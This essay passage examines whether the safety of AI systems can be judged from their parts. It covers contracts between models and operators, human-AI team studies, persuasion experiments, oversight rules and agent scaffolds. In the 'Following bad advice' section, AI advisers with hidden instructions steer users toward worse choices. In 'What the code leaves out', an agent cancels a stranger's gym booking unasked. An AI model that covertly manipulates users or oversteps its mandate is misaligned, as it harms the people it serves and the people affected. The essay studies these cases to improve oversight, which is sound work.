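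Removing capabilities from such an inventory never makes anything new possible, so every subset of a safe set is safe. If the hospital computes the closure for a model together with everything that any of its staff can access, and finds nothing forbidden, it has cleared every member of staff at once. The computation is also fast, since its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rules.

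The lists are hard to write. Nobody has a complete inventory of what a general-purpose model can do, and the operator's list changes whenever the operator gets a new password or meets a helpful colleague. The rules may also be incomplete. A hospital that never thought of the address list as a possible result would have no rule for it, and the closure would look safe.

Failure rates are no easier to combine than verdicts. Suppose an operator has two models check each plan, and each model misses 1% of the dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, both models miss the same dangerous plan only 0.01% of the time. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, both miss 1%, and the second check adds nothing. Testing each model separately gives the same 1% figure in either case. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee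 Architecture Is Structurally Required* that even different language models may fail together, because they share much of their training data.

### A contract between a model and its operator

Engineers have a method for inferring the safety of a whole from its parts, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part comes with a contract. The *assumption* A describes what the part may expect from its surroundings, and the *guarantee* G describes what it will do if those expectations hold. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use the standard definition, in which a component M meets its contract if

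⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where ⟦M⟧ is the set of everything M might do and Ā is the set of cases in which the assumption is false. Whatever M does must either fulfil the guarantee or happen when the assumption has already failed. In their example, an agent issues refunds. It assumes that a separate service gives it valid information about what it may refund, and it guarantees to stay within the authorised limit.

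An engineer who combines two parts has to show that each part's guarantee satisfies the other's assumptions, and that the guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole. Suppose a veterinary nurse uses a model to calculate doses of a drug, and no dog may receive more than 12 mg per kilogram of its true weight.

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The number entered is the dog's weight in kilograms, and is at most 5% too high | The recommended dose is at most 12 mg per kilogram of true weight |
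| Nurse | The model prints the dose in milligrams | The nurse enters the weight as the model assumes, and gives the recommended dose |

The model's developers can verify its contract without meeting the nurse, and the clinic can check the nurse's contract without examining the model. If the model never recommends more than 11 mg for each unit entered, the dose is at most 11 × 1.05 = 11.55 mg per kilogram of true weight, which is within the limit. If the model also prints the dose in milligrams, the two contracts together imply that no dog gets too much, so in this case checking the parts does show that the whole is safe.

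Suppose the nurse weighs a 20 kg dog on a scale that shows pounds and enters 44. The model may then recommend 484 mg, or about 24 mg per kilogram, twice the limit. The model has still met its contract, because the contract's assumption was false. An auditor who retested the model after the accident would find nothing wrong with it.

Small breaches need not be so serious. If the nurse's scale reads 10% too high, the dose is at most 12.1 mg per kilogram, barely over the limit. Bensalem and colleagues propose *robust contracts*, in which a slightly broken assumption weakens the guarantee in proportion instead of cancelling it. This requires a measure of how badly an assumption has been broken. Weight has an obvious measure, but they acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable one for the meaning of instructions and plans, which are mostly what operators give to language models.

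### How strong the combined guarantee is

Real parts keep their contracts only some of the time. Bensalem and colleagues consider a robot in a care home with three layers of checks: one on the plan, one on the state of the building and one on the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then all three hold together with probability at least

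p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

whether or not their failures are related. Three layers that each hold 99% of the time therefore give at least 97%. A hundred such layers would give a lower limit of zero, so the method is weak for long chains unless somebody also measures how the layers depend on one another.

If two parts work correctly with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both do is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If the nurse enters the weight correctly 90% of the time and the model gets the dose right 99.9% of the time, both are right at least 89.9% of the time. Improving the model to 99.99% raises this minimum only to 89.99%. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from the nurse's errors, which no test of the model will reveal.

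The exact probability that the nurse and the model both do their part is the nurse's success rate multiplied by the model's success rate in the cases where the nurse has done hers. If researchers enter every weight correctly in a laboratory test, they measure only the model's rate. The dog may still be fine when one of the two fails, for example if the nurse enters too low a weight, so these figures are lower limits on safety and don't predict how often dogs will be harmed.

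### Promises that depend on each other

Contracts can also fail to protect anyone when each part has to act only if the other does. Suppose the model will remind the nurse to weigh a dog every week if she reports its weight, and she will report the weight every week if the model reminds her. If neither does anything, both assumptions are false and neither contract is broken, but nobody weighs the dog.

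Putting the duties in order solves this problem. The model sends the first reminder unconditionally, and each later duty depends only on what the other party has already done. The nurse must then report in the first week, the model must send a reminder in the second, and so on. An engineer who checked each contract separately and ignored the order could miss the problem.

A hostile operator is a greater difficulty. The developer of a predictor could write a contract that assumes users will not harm anybody with the forecasts. A landlord who wants tenants out can break that assumption without any single query revealing it. The contract then helps establish who was at fault, but doesn't protect the tenants. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes contract-based design as a response to complex supply chains, in which separate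 firms build the parts. A manufacturer can test a part when the supplier delivers it, but no equivalent test exists for an operator's intentions.

The safety case for Scientist AI has the form of such a contract. It doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, and stating this exclusion is useful because it identifies the assumption that somebody else has to make sure holds.

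### Accidents in which every part worked

The engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that designers overlook assumptions about how parts interact. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

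Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, as opposed to one in which a part breaks. She concludes that "safety is a system property, not a component property", and that designers must control it at the system level.

The book's other well-known case is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had returned to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice, and the captain could not see the doors and had no warning light. The crew had lowered the bow with ballast to suit an unfamiliar berth, and the car deck had no dividers to contain the water. Leveson argues that the people in charge of design, scheduling and operation each made sensible decisions with the information they had. The case is less clear-cut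 than the spacecraft, because somebody failed to close the doors. But one of the ferry's sister ships had once crossed safely with its doors open, so the open doors were not enough on their own to cause the disaster.

Engineers would have found the Mars Polar Lander's fault if the software's contract had included the assumption that the legs signal only on landing, and somebody had compared that assumption with what the legs did. But this comparison is a check of the whole system, so it doesn't show that checking each part is enough. It also works only for interactions that somebody has thought of.

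Checking each part also falls short because safety depends on where people use the parts. Leveson's healthcare article *Safety-III* (2026) compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping centre. The gun is equally reliable in both places. Similarly, the same model for writing database queries may be safe when a student uses it with practice data and unsafe when the hospital clerk uses it.

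People can even make a system safer by being unreliable. Leveson's book mentions operators who prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the situation. If the nurse sees a dose of 484 mg, thinks it is too high and gives nothing, she breaks her promise to give the recommended dose but saves the dog. A better contract would let her withhold a dose. An operator who promises to follow a model in every case, as the trading diarist nearly did, gives up this protection.

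### Is safety ever a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply a similar argument to AI. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the harm contained in the link or attachment. A model that sees only the request for an email can't tell whether it came from a criminal or an office manager, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

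A model that never states a falsehood can still be used to mislead people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy far more than false ones did. Someone could ask the model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

They recommend placing most defences where the harm would occur, such as in email filters. They also note that a company that runs its own model can look for misuse across an account's whole history. This is much easier than judging single requests, because hundreds of queries reveal more about a user's purpose. For a human-model pair, the history may show the planning loop: the same goal, a series of candidate actions, and reports of what happened after each. A landlord who ran a private copy of the model would avoid this check.

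The essay dates from March 2024, when models mostly answered questions. A model working as an agent may now open the link or read the attachment itself, so it has more of the context. But an operator who wants to hide the purpose can still divide the work and keep the revealing part from the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and biased outputs. They grant that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also say that testing models and training them to refuse have some use.

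The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting on open models, takes a similar position. It describes safety as at least as much a property of systems as of models, but calls the safety of the underlying model "crucial" and advises developers to consult safety benchmarks before choosing a model.

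Closure gives a more specific reason to change the model. The address list requires both the login and the query. If the model can't write such queries, the pair can't produce the list, whoever the clerk is. The developer needs to make this change only once, whereas controlling the logins would mean making changes at every hospital. The argument fails if the clerk can get the query from another model or a textbook, so it is strongest for rare abilities that few models have.

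Other dangers, such as a hidden goal that distorts a model's answers, start in the model, and only work on the model and its training can address them. The Scientist AI programme focuses on this kind of danger, which exists even when the user means no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with people who use an ordinary model to do harm. These positions conflict only if someone claims that solving one problem also solves the other.

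*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed by experiment that testing models one at a time can miss harms that come from using several together.

### What evaluators and regulators check

Evaluation has started to move from models to systems. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, about 80% of them from 2025 and 2026. They argue that evidence about components is not enough because failures often arise from how planners, memory, tools and users interact, so evaluators should examine whole sequences of actions. The largest group, 105 papers, was mainly about how agents behave. Only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays safe as its memory, software and surroundings change. These counts do not measure the quality of the evidence.

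That small number matters for human-model pairs because both members change. According to Bensalem and colleagues, if a developer updates the model, the contracts keep their structure but somebody has to measure the probabilities again. A clinic that tested its nurses with last year's model therefore has little evidence about this year's. Leveson recommends more generally that organisations keep checking whether a design's assumptions still hold in use.

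Tests of systems can give quite different results from tests of text. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark of sixteen agents, none of which scored above 60% for safety overall. The score was 68.4% for content safety but only 30.4% for behavioural safety. They caution that the gap may have several causes.

Some checks now run while a system is in use. Xiao and colleagues turned contracts into small programs that monitor an agent's calls to its tools and can block a call before it takes effect. The programs distinguish a broken guarantee, which is the agent's fault, from a failed assumption, which is not. In the clinic, such a program could compare the number 44 with the dog's weight at its last visit and stop the calculation. On four benchmarks, the method performed about as well as checks that use a language model as a judge, and was much faster. Two of the three authors work at a company,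 Sponsio Labs. The method requires access to the actions being checked, so it suits software agents better than a person who reads an answer and then picks up a syringe.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats models and systems separately. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the model itself, including with adversarial tests, and must assess and reduce its large-scale risks. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the rules apply to the whole product. The provider must manage the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and must design the system so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. These duties take effect in stages.

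Mirto and colleagues report that separate EU rules already require medical device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on how manufacturers can plan changes to AI-enabled devices in advance, but its broader guidance on managing these devices' software over its lifetime is still a draft.

Rules of this kind apply best to a product with a stated purpose and an identifiable provider. A landlord's use of a general-purpose chatbot to help empty a building of its tenants probably falls outside the high-risk category, because the Act defines that category by a list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Even if the developer has to evaluate the model, nobody has to evaluate the landlord and the model together.

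## What the human contributes in practice

To evaluate a landlord and a model together, a regulator would have to find out what the landlord does with the model's answers. An operator who weighs each answer and discards the bad ones is steering, as defenders of cyborgism hope, and can catch the model's mistakes. If the operator carries out whatever the model prints, they contribute a goal, some money and physical work, but little judgment. Chess players were among the first to test how much a person adds to a strong program.

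### Centaur chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov describes the idea of humans and machines playing as partners, which he hoped would produce the best chess ever played. This became Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer throughout the game. Players called such a team a *centaur*. Grandmasters won the early events. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the format, Viswanathan Anand won three times in a row from 1999 and Vladimir Kramnik won in 2002.

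In 2005, two American amateurs won a "freestyle" chess tournament, held by the website Playchess.com, that was open to any mix of people and computers. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Garry Kasparov*, they used three ordinary machines and beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they directed their computers to look deeply into the positions that mattered. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process, which others now call Kasparov's law.

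The amateurs contributed judgment about where to use computing time and which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Superior knowledge of chess can't explain their win, since three chess programs beat three former world champions 8–4 in Bilbao that November, as ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* reports. The amateurs' contribution was real, but one tournament is weak evidence for a general rule.

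The teams' advantage over programs alone also didn't last, though no single match marks when it ended. The economist Tyler Cowen still held up freestyle teams as a model for human work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. By the late 2010s, however, chess programs were so strong that a person who overruled one was much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one.

### When overruling a machine helps

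Some arithmetic shows why the advantage disappeared even though the people had not become any worse. Suppose that a machine's suggestion is right with probability p. The operator replaces a fraction c of the wrong suggestions with right ones, but also replaces a fraction f of the right suggestions with wrong ones. The pair is then right with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

This is higher than p only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p). For an operator who corrects half of the machine's mistakes and spoils one in twenty of its good suggestions, c/f is 10.

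| Machine alone is right | Pair is right | Ratio c/f needed to improve on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9 |
| 99% | 94.6% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 95.0% | 999 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row, but they add 11.5 percentage points with the weakest machine and subtract almost five with the strongest. An operator who understands this may sensibly stop overruling the strong machine. The pair then does as well as the machine alone, and the operator no longer influences the choice.

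Chess makes a program look more capable in one respect, because every player has the same goal and that goal is built into the program. When someone plans a career or a vaccine, a suggestion can be bad simply because it doesn't suit that person's goals. An operator who is worse than the model at forecasting may still be the only one who can notice the mismatch.

### What human-AI teams gain and lose

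Most research on such teams concerns more ordinary tasks, such as diagnosing patients or spotting fake reviews. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

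The teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If scores are normally distributed, the average team would score at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

The average combines two opposite results. When the human alone was better than the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that gave people the same kind of help on different tasks, from an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the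 AI.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams showed a performance loss when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

These experiments mostly used older AI systems that classify or predict. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents update it as new studies appear by searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers.

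| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also measured the AI alone |
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So the result holds on an almost entirely different set of studies. The larger loss in 2026 doesn't show that teams are getting worse, because the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. In the new analysis, the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they accept that the agents may have missed or misread studies.

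In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since nobody assigned the studies to one arrangement or the other. The finding fits the story of the 2005 tournament, where the amateurs directed the search and left the calculation to the machines. In the 2024 analysis, by contrast, humans made the final decision after seeing the AI's input in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

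Neither analysis provides much evidence about pairs that do what neither member could do alone. The 2024 analysis required a score for the AI by itself, which excludes cases like Conyngham's, where a chatbot could not have ordered a vaccine. A team can therefore be worse than its AI at choosing the right answer but much better at carrying out tasks.

### Following bad advice

A team can fall short of its AI because the person overrules good advice too often or accepts bad advice too readily. Experimenters can separate these two errors by controlling the advice. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced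 radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong.

AI advisers with a hidden aim can mislead people about everyday choices too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated four options for a decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. They then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. One option was best by design, but some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse one. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful,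 including 86.8% of those who discussed a financial decision with one.

A predictor with no stake in outcomes would not try to mislead anyone in this way. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that the operator would notice if the predictor did have a stake.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the most relevant experiment for an operator who plans. Its 50 participants were professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme for its members. They had to make four choices on which experts could reasonably differ. One was whether to measure success by crop per hectare or by yield per dollar spent, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

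For every choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its side, but it had hidden instructions to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

A coin toss determined the agent's option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. The toss therefore changed how often they chose a given option by 72 percentage points, from about 14% to 86%. Afterwards, most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

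It can be reasonable to accept a good argument for one of two equally defensible options, and participants had little reason to resist when the consultant's client was fictional. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. The researchers work at or with the company that makes the agent, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

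Even on the charitable reading, a coin flip decided most of the analysis, and the people who signed it did not know. In ordinary use, the model's own tendencies decide instead. Thousands of analysts who consult the same model could then make the same debatable choice, each believing it was their own.

### Rules that rely on human oversight

Many laws respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they require abilities people lack, because people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, even when told to use their discretion. He also argued that the policies do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use and letting an agency blame the official overseeing it when it fails. Green would instead require the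 agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence beforehand that the proposed oversight works.

The mammogram study and the trial with the coin support Green. The bird pictures are evidence against a sweeping version of his claim, because people who were better than the AI at the task corrected it very effectively. His argument is therefore strongest where the AI outperforms its overseer, which is also where an organisation has most reason to use the AI.

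In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, an oversight rule makes the operator responsible for a guarantee without any test of whether the operator can keep it. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring competent overseers for high-risk systems. But a radiologist who is good at reading scans is not necessarily good at noticing a model's wrong suggestions, so a regulator would have to test the two skills separately.

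### The time it takes to check

Operators who could catch a model's mistakes may not have time to check for them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu said that among the scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

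About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scientists came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. How much work checking takes depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof, while a prediction about a protein may take weeks to test in a laboratory.

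Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. On average, the academics asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise, which suggests that they were choosing which answers to scrutinise. They may also have checked other answers without telling the chatbot.

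Agents that work on their own make the problem worse. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees work with interactively worked six hours for every hour of employee time. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents, so part of the judging now relies on additional software.

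The chess amateurs also had more analysis than they could examine, and they succeeded because they knew which parts to check. No operator in this position can examine every answer, so they still judge the model's work only if they can find the few answers that need attention.

### Whether the operator's goals stay their own

An operator who accepts nearly all the advice might still choose the goal it serves. A landlord could carry out every suggestion and still be the only one who wants the tenants gone. This is the last remaining argument for the view that only the human directs the system, and it fails if the advice changes what the operator wants.

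Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI designed to do what its user intends will deplete the user's agency. Intentions form partly in response to the world, including the AI, so a system that tries to satisfy them may also reshape them. Safety researchers often aim for such AI as if the user's intentions were fixed beforehand. In the paper's simulations, a truthful and non-coercive AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

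A model's small but consistent influence could shift a person's preference more than larger, random everyday influences. Suppose that each everyday influence pushes the preference by 0.1 in a random direction, while the model pushes it by 0.01, always in the same direction. After a thousand pushes of each kind, the random ones mostly cancel out, typically leaving a shift of about 3, while the model's add up to 10. This calculation assumes that small pushes accumulate and never fade, which experiments would need to test.

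Scientists already let models influence their aims to some extent. Liao and colleagues found that academics exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to help refine or evaluate it. The model therefore has the most influence on the goal before the researcher has settled on a question.

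In other cases, advice changes what people do without changing their understanding much. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their understanding of the economics. These people kept their own goal of managing their money and adopted the assistant's means of pursuing it.

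### Twenty-one points or one

The best evidence on whether AI can change what people think comes from politics, and two large studies from 2026 seem to have opposite results.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

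In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

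Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to daily use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arrangements:

- a chatbot that, for eight weeks, quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade

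The eight weeks of hints shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Both figures come from one experiment, so differences in the people or the policy can't explain the gap. The small effects of the hints evidently did not add up as the simulations suggest.

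Both studies found that a focused conversation changes minds, but they differ on how often such conversations will take place. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

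That reasoning is sound for voters, who seldom ask a chatbot about tariffs, but weaker for an operator who plans. Such an operator raises the same topic every day and asks the model to argue about it at length, which is more like the focused conversation than the eight weeks of hints.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. An operator who returns to the model every morning would renew the effect long before it faded. None of these experiments measured the effect of daily use, though, and opinions about a policy may be easier to change than what somebody wants from life.

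*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue for a side shifted people's views, while models that only gave information had no measurable effect. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as weaken it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting these theories.

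Both results support using a predictor with no stake in outcomes, because its honesty and indifference appear to protect the operator's aims as well as the accuracy of the forecasts. The results are less reassuring about chatbots whose instructions the user cannot see. Showing people those instructions may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants had read its actual instructions, including the one to conceal its aim.

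### How to recognise an operator who judges

An organisation can find out what its operators contribute by looking at how they treat the model's advice. Rejections are the easiest thing to count. An operator who never rejects anything is only carrying out the advice, unless the model is never wrong. But a rejection rate that looks healthy can be misleading. Suppose two operators each receive 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them bad, and each rejects 100. Assume too that rejecting a bad suggestion leads to a good decision and rejecting a good one leads to a bad decision.

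| Operator | Bad suggestions rejected | Good suggestions rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Rejects 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Rejects with judgment | 60 | 40 | 920 |

The last two operators have the same rejection rate, but one improves on the model and the other does worse than no oversight. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which suggestions were bad. With real decisions, this may take years to become clear, and sometimes it never does.

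A clinic can solve this problem with *planted errors*. It could occasionally show a nurse a dose of 484 mg for a 20 kg dog and see whether she queries it, with a safeguard to make sure that no dog receives the drug. If she misses all 20 planted errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that she would catch fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind. The planted errors must be as subtle and as rare as real ones, because people look harder when they find a mistake in every tenth answer than when they find one a year. An operator's own impression is a poor substitute for such a test. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether participants felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

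Asking operators for their reasons is less informative than it sounds. The analysts in the coin-toss trial could give reasons, but most of them repeated the agent's. An organisation can learn more by having operators record a view before they see the advice and asking them afterwards what evidence would have changed their decision. It can also copy the trial by randomly varying which of two defensible options the model favours and counting how often operators follow it. An operator with a view of their own would mostly choose the same option whichever one the model favoured.

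A short approval time can show that the operator did not exercise judgment. At 240 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about 74 seconds to read, so an operator who approves such replies after ten seconds has not read them. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the operator did exercise judgment, since they may have been doing something else. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a proposal by the researcher Michael Schrage to hold each of an agent's proposed decisions, and the reasoning behind it, for review before anyone acts. This guarantees that the operator has time to think, and planting errors among the held decisions would show whether the operator uses that time.

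## When a program takes over the operator's part

Human operators take time to review every decision, and the quickest way to save that time is to replace them with a program. A scaffold does this by calling the model, storing the results and carrying out the actions itself. Comparing scaffolds with human operators also helps to show which of an operator's contributions a planning loop needs.

### One turn of the loop

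The experimenter in the trading diary spent six months on work that code could mostly have done. In a hypothetical scaffold for the same job, one cycle might go like this:

1. *Written goal.* A text file contains a sentence that somebody typed once: "Grow this $100 account by trading shares in very small American companies."
2. *Prompt.* When the market closes, the code downloads the prices. It combines them with the goal, the account balance, the log of earlier trades and a list of commands that the model may use.
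3. *Proposed action.* The model's output contains some reasoning, then a command in a fixed format, such as an order for four shares at no more than $2.10 each.
4. *Tool call.* The code extracts the command, checks it against a spending limit and sends it to the broker.
5. *Stored result.* The broker's system reports a purchase of only three shares, and the code adds this to the log.
6. *Next prompt.* The code calls the model again with the longer log. The model can order another share or print a word that means it has finished. The code stops after ten rounds in any case.

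Each piece supplies one of the parts of agency that owencb distinguished, or connects them:

| Piece of the scaffolded system | What it supplies | Who supplied it in the trading diary |
|---|---|---|
| The goal file | Goals | The experimenter |
| The prices and the log | Situational awareness, including memory | Mostly the experimenter |
| The model's output | Planning capacity | ChatGPT |
| The code that sends orders, and the account | Implementation capacity | The experimenter, with help from code |
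| The repeated calls | The loop that connects the other parts | The experimenter, by returning every trading day |

Without the stored result, the system would not be much of an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' finding implies that news of a change has to reach some part of the system and alter what it does. A scaffold that ignored the broker's replies would keep ordering shares after the money ran out. With the replies in the prompt, the model's output can change when the effects of its actions change. The whole system can then be a goal-directed agent even if the model is a pure predictor.

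### What the code leaves out

Human operators also bring standing values, which are easy to leave out of a job description. *AI Safety* recounts a case reported by ABC News in which an Australian who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this weakness by removing the first person on the waitlist, which moved its user up to third. The user had not asked for this and immediately told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

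A friend doing the same favour would probably not need a rule against cancelling a stranger's place. The goal file contains only what somebody thought to write in it, so any other restraints have to come from the model's training or the scaffold's checks. The file also stays the same when its author's wishes change. A landlord who changes their mind stops asking a predictor for help, but a scaffold would continue until somebody stopped it or edited the file.

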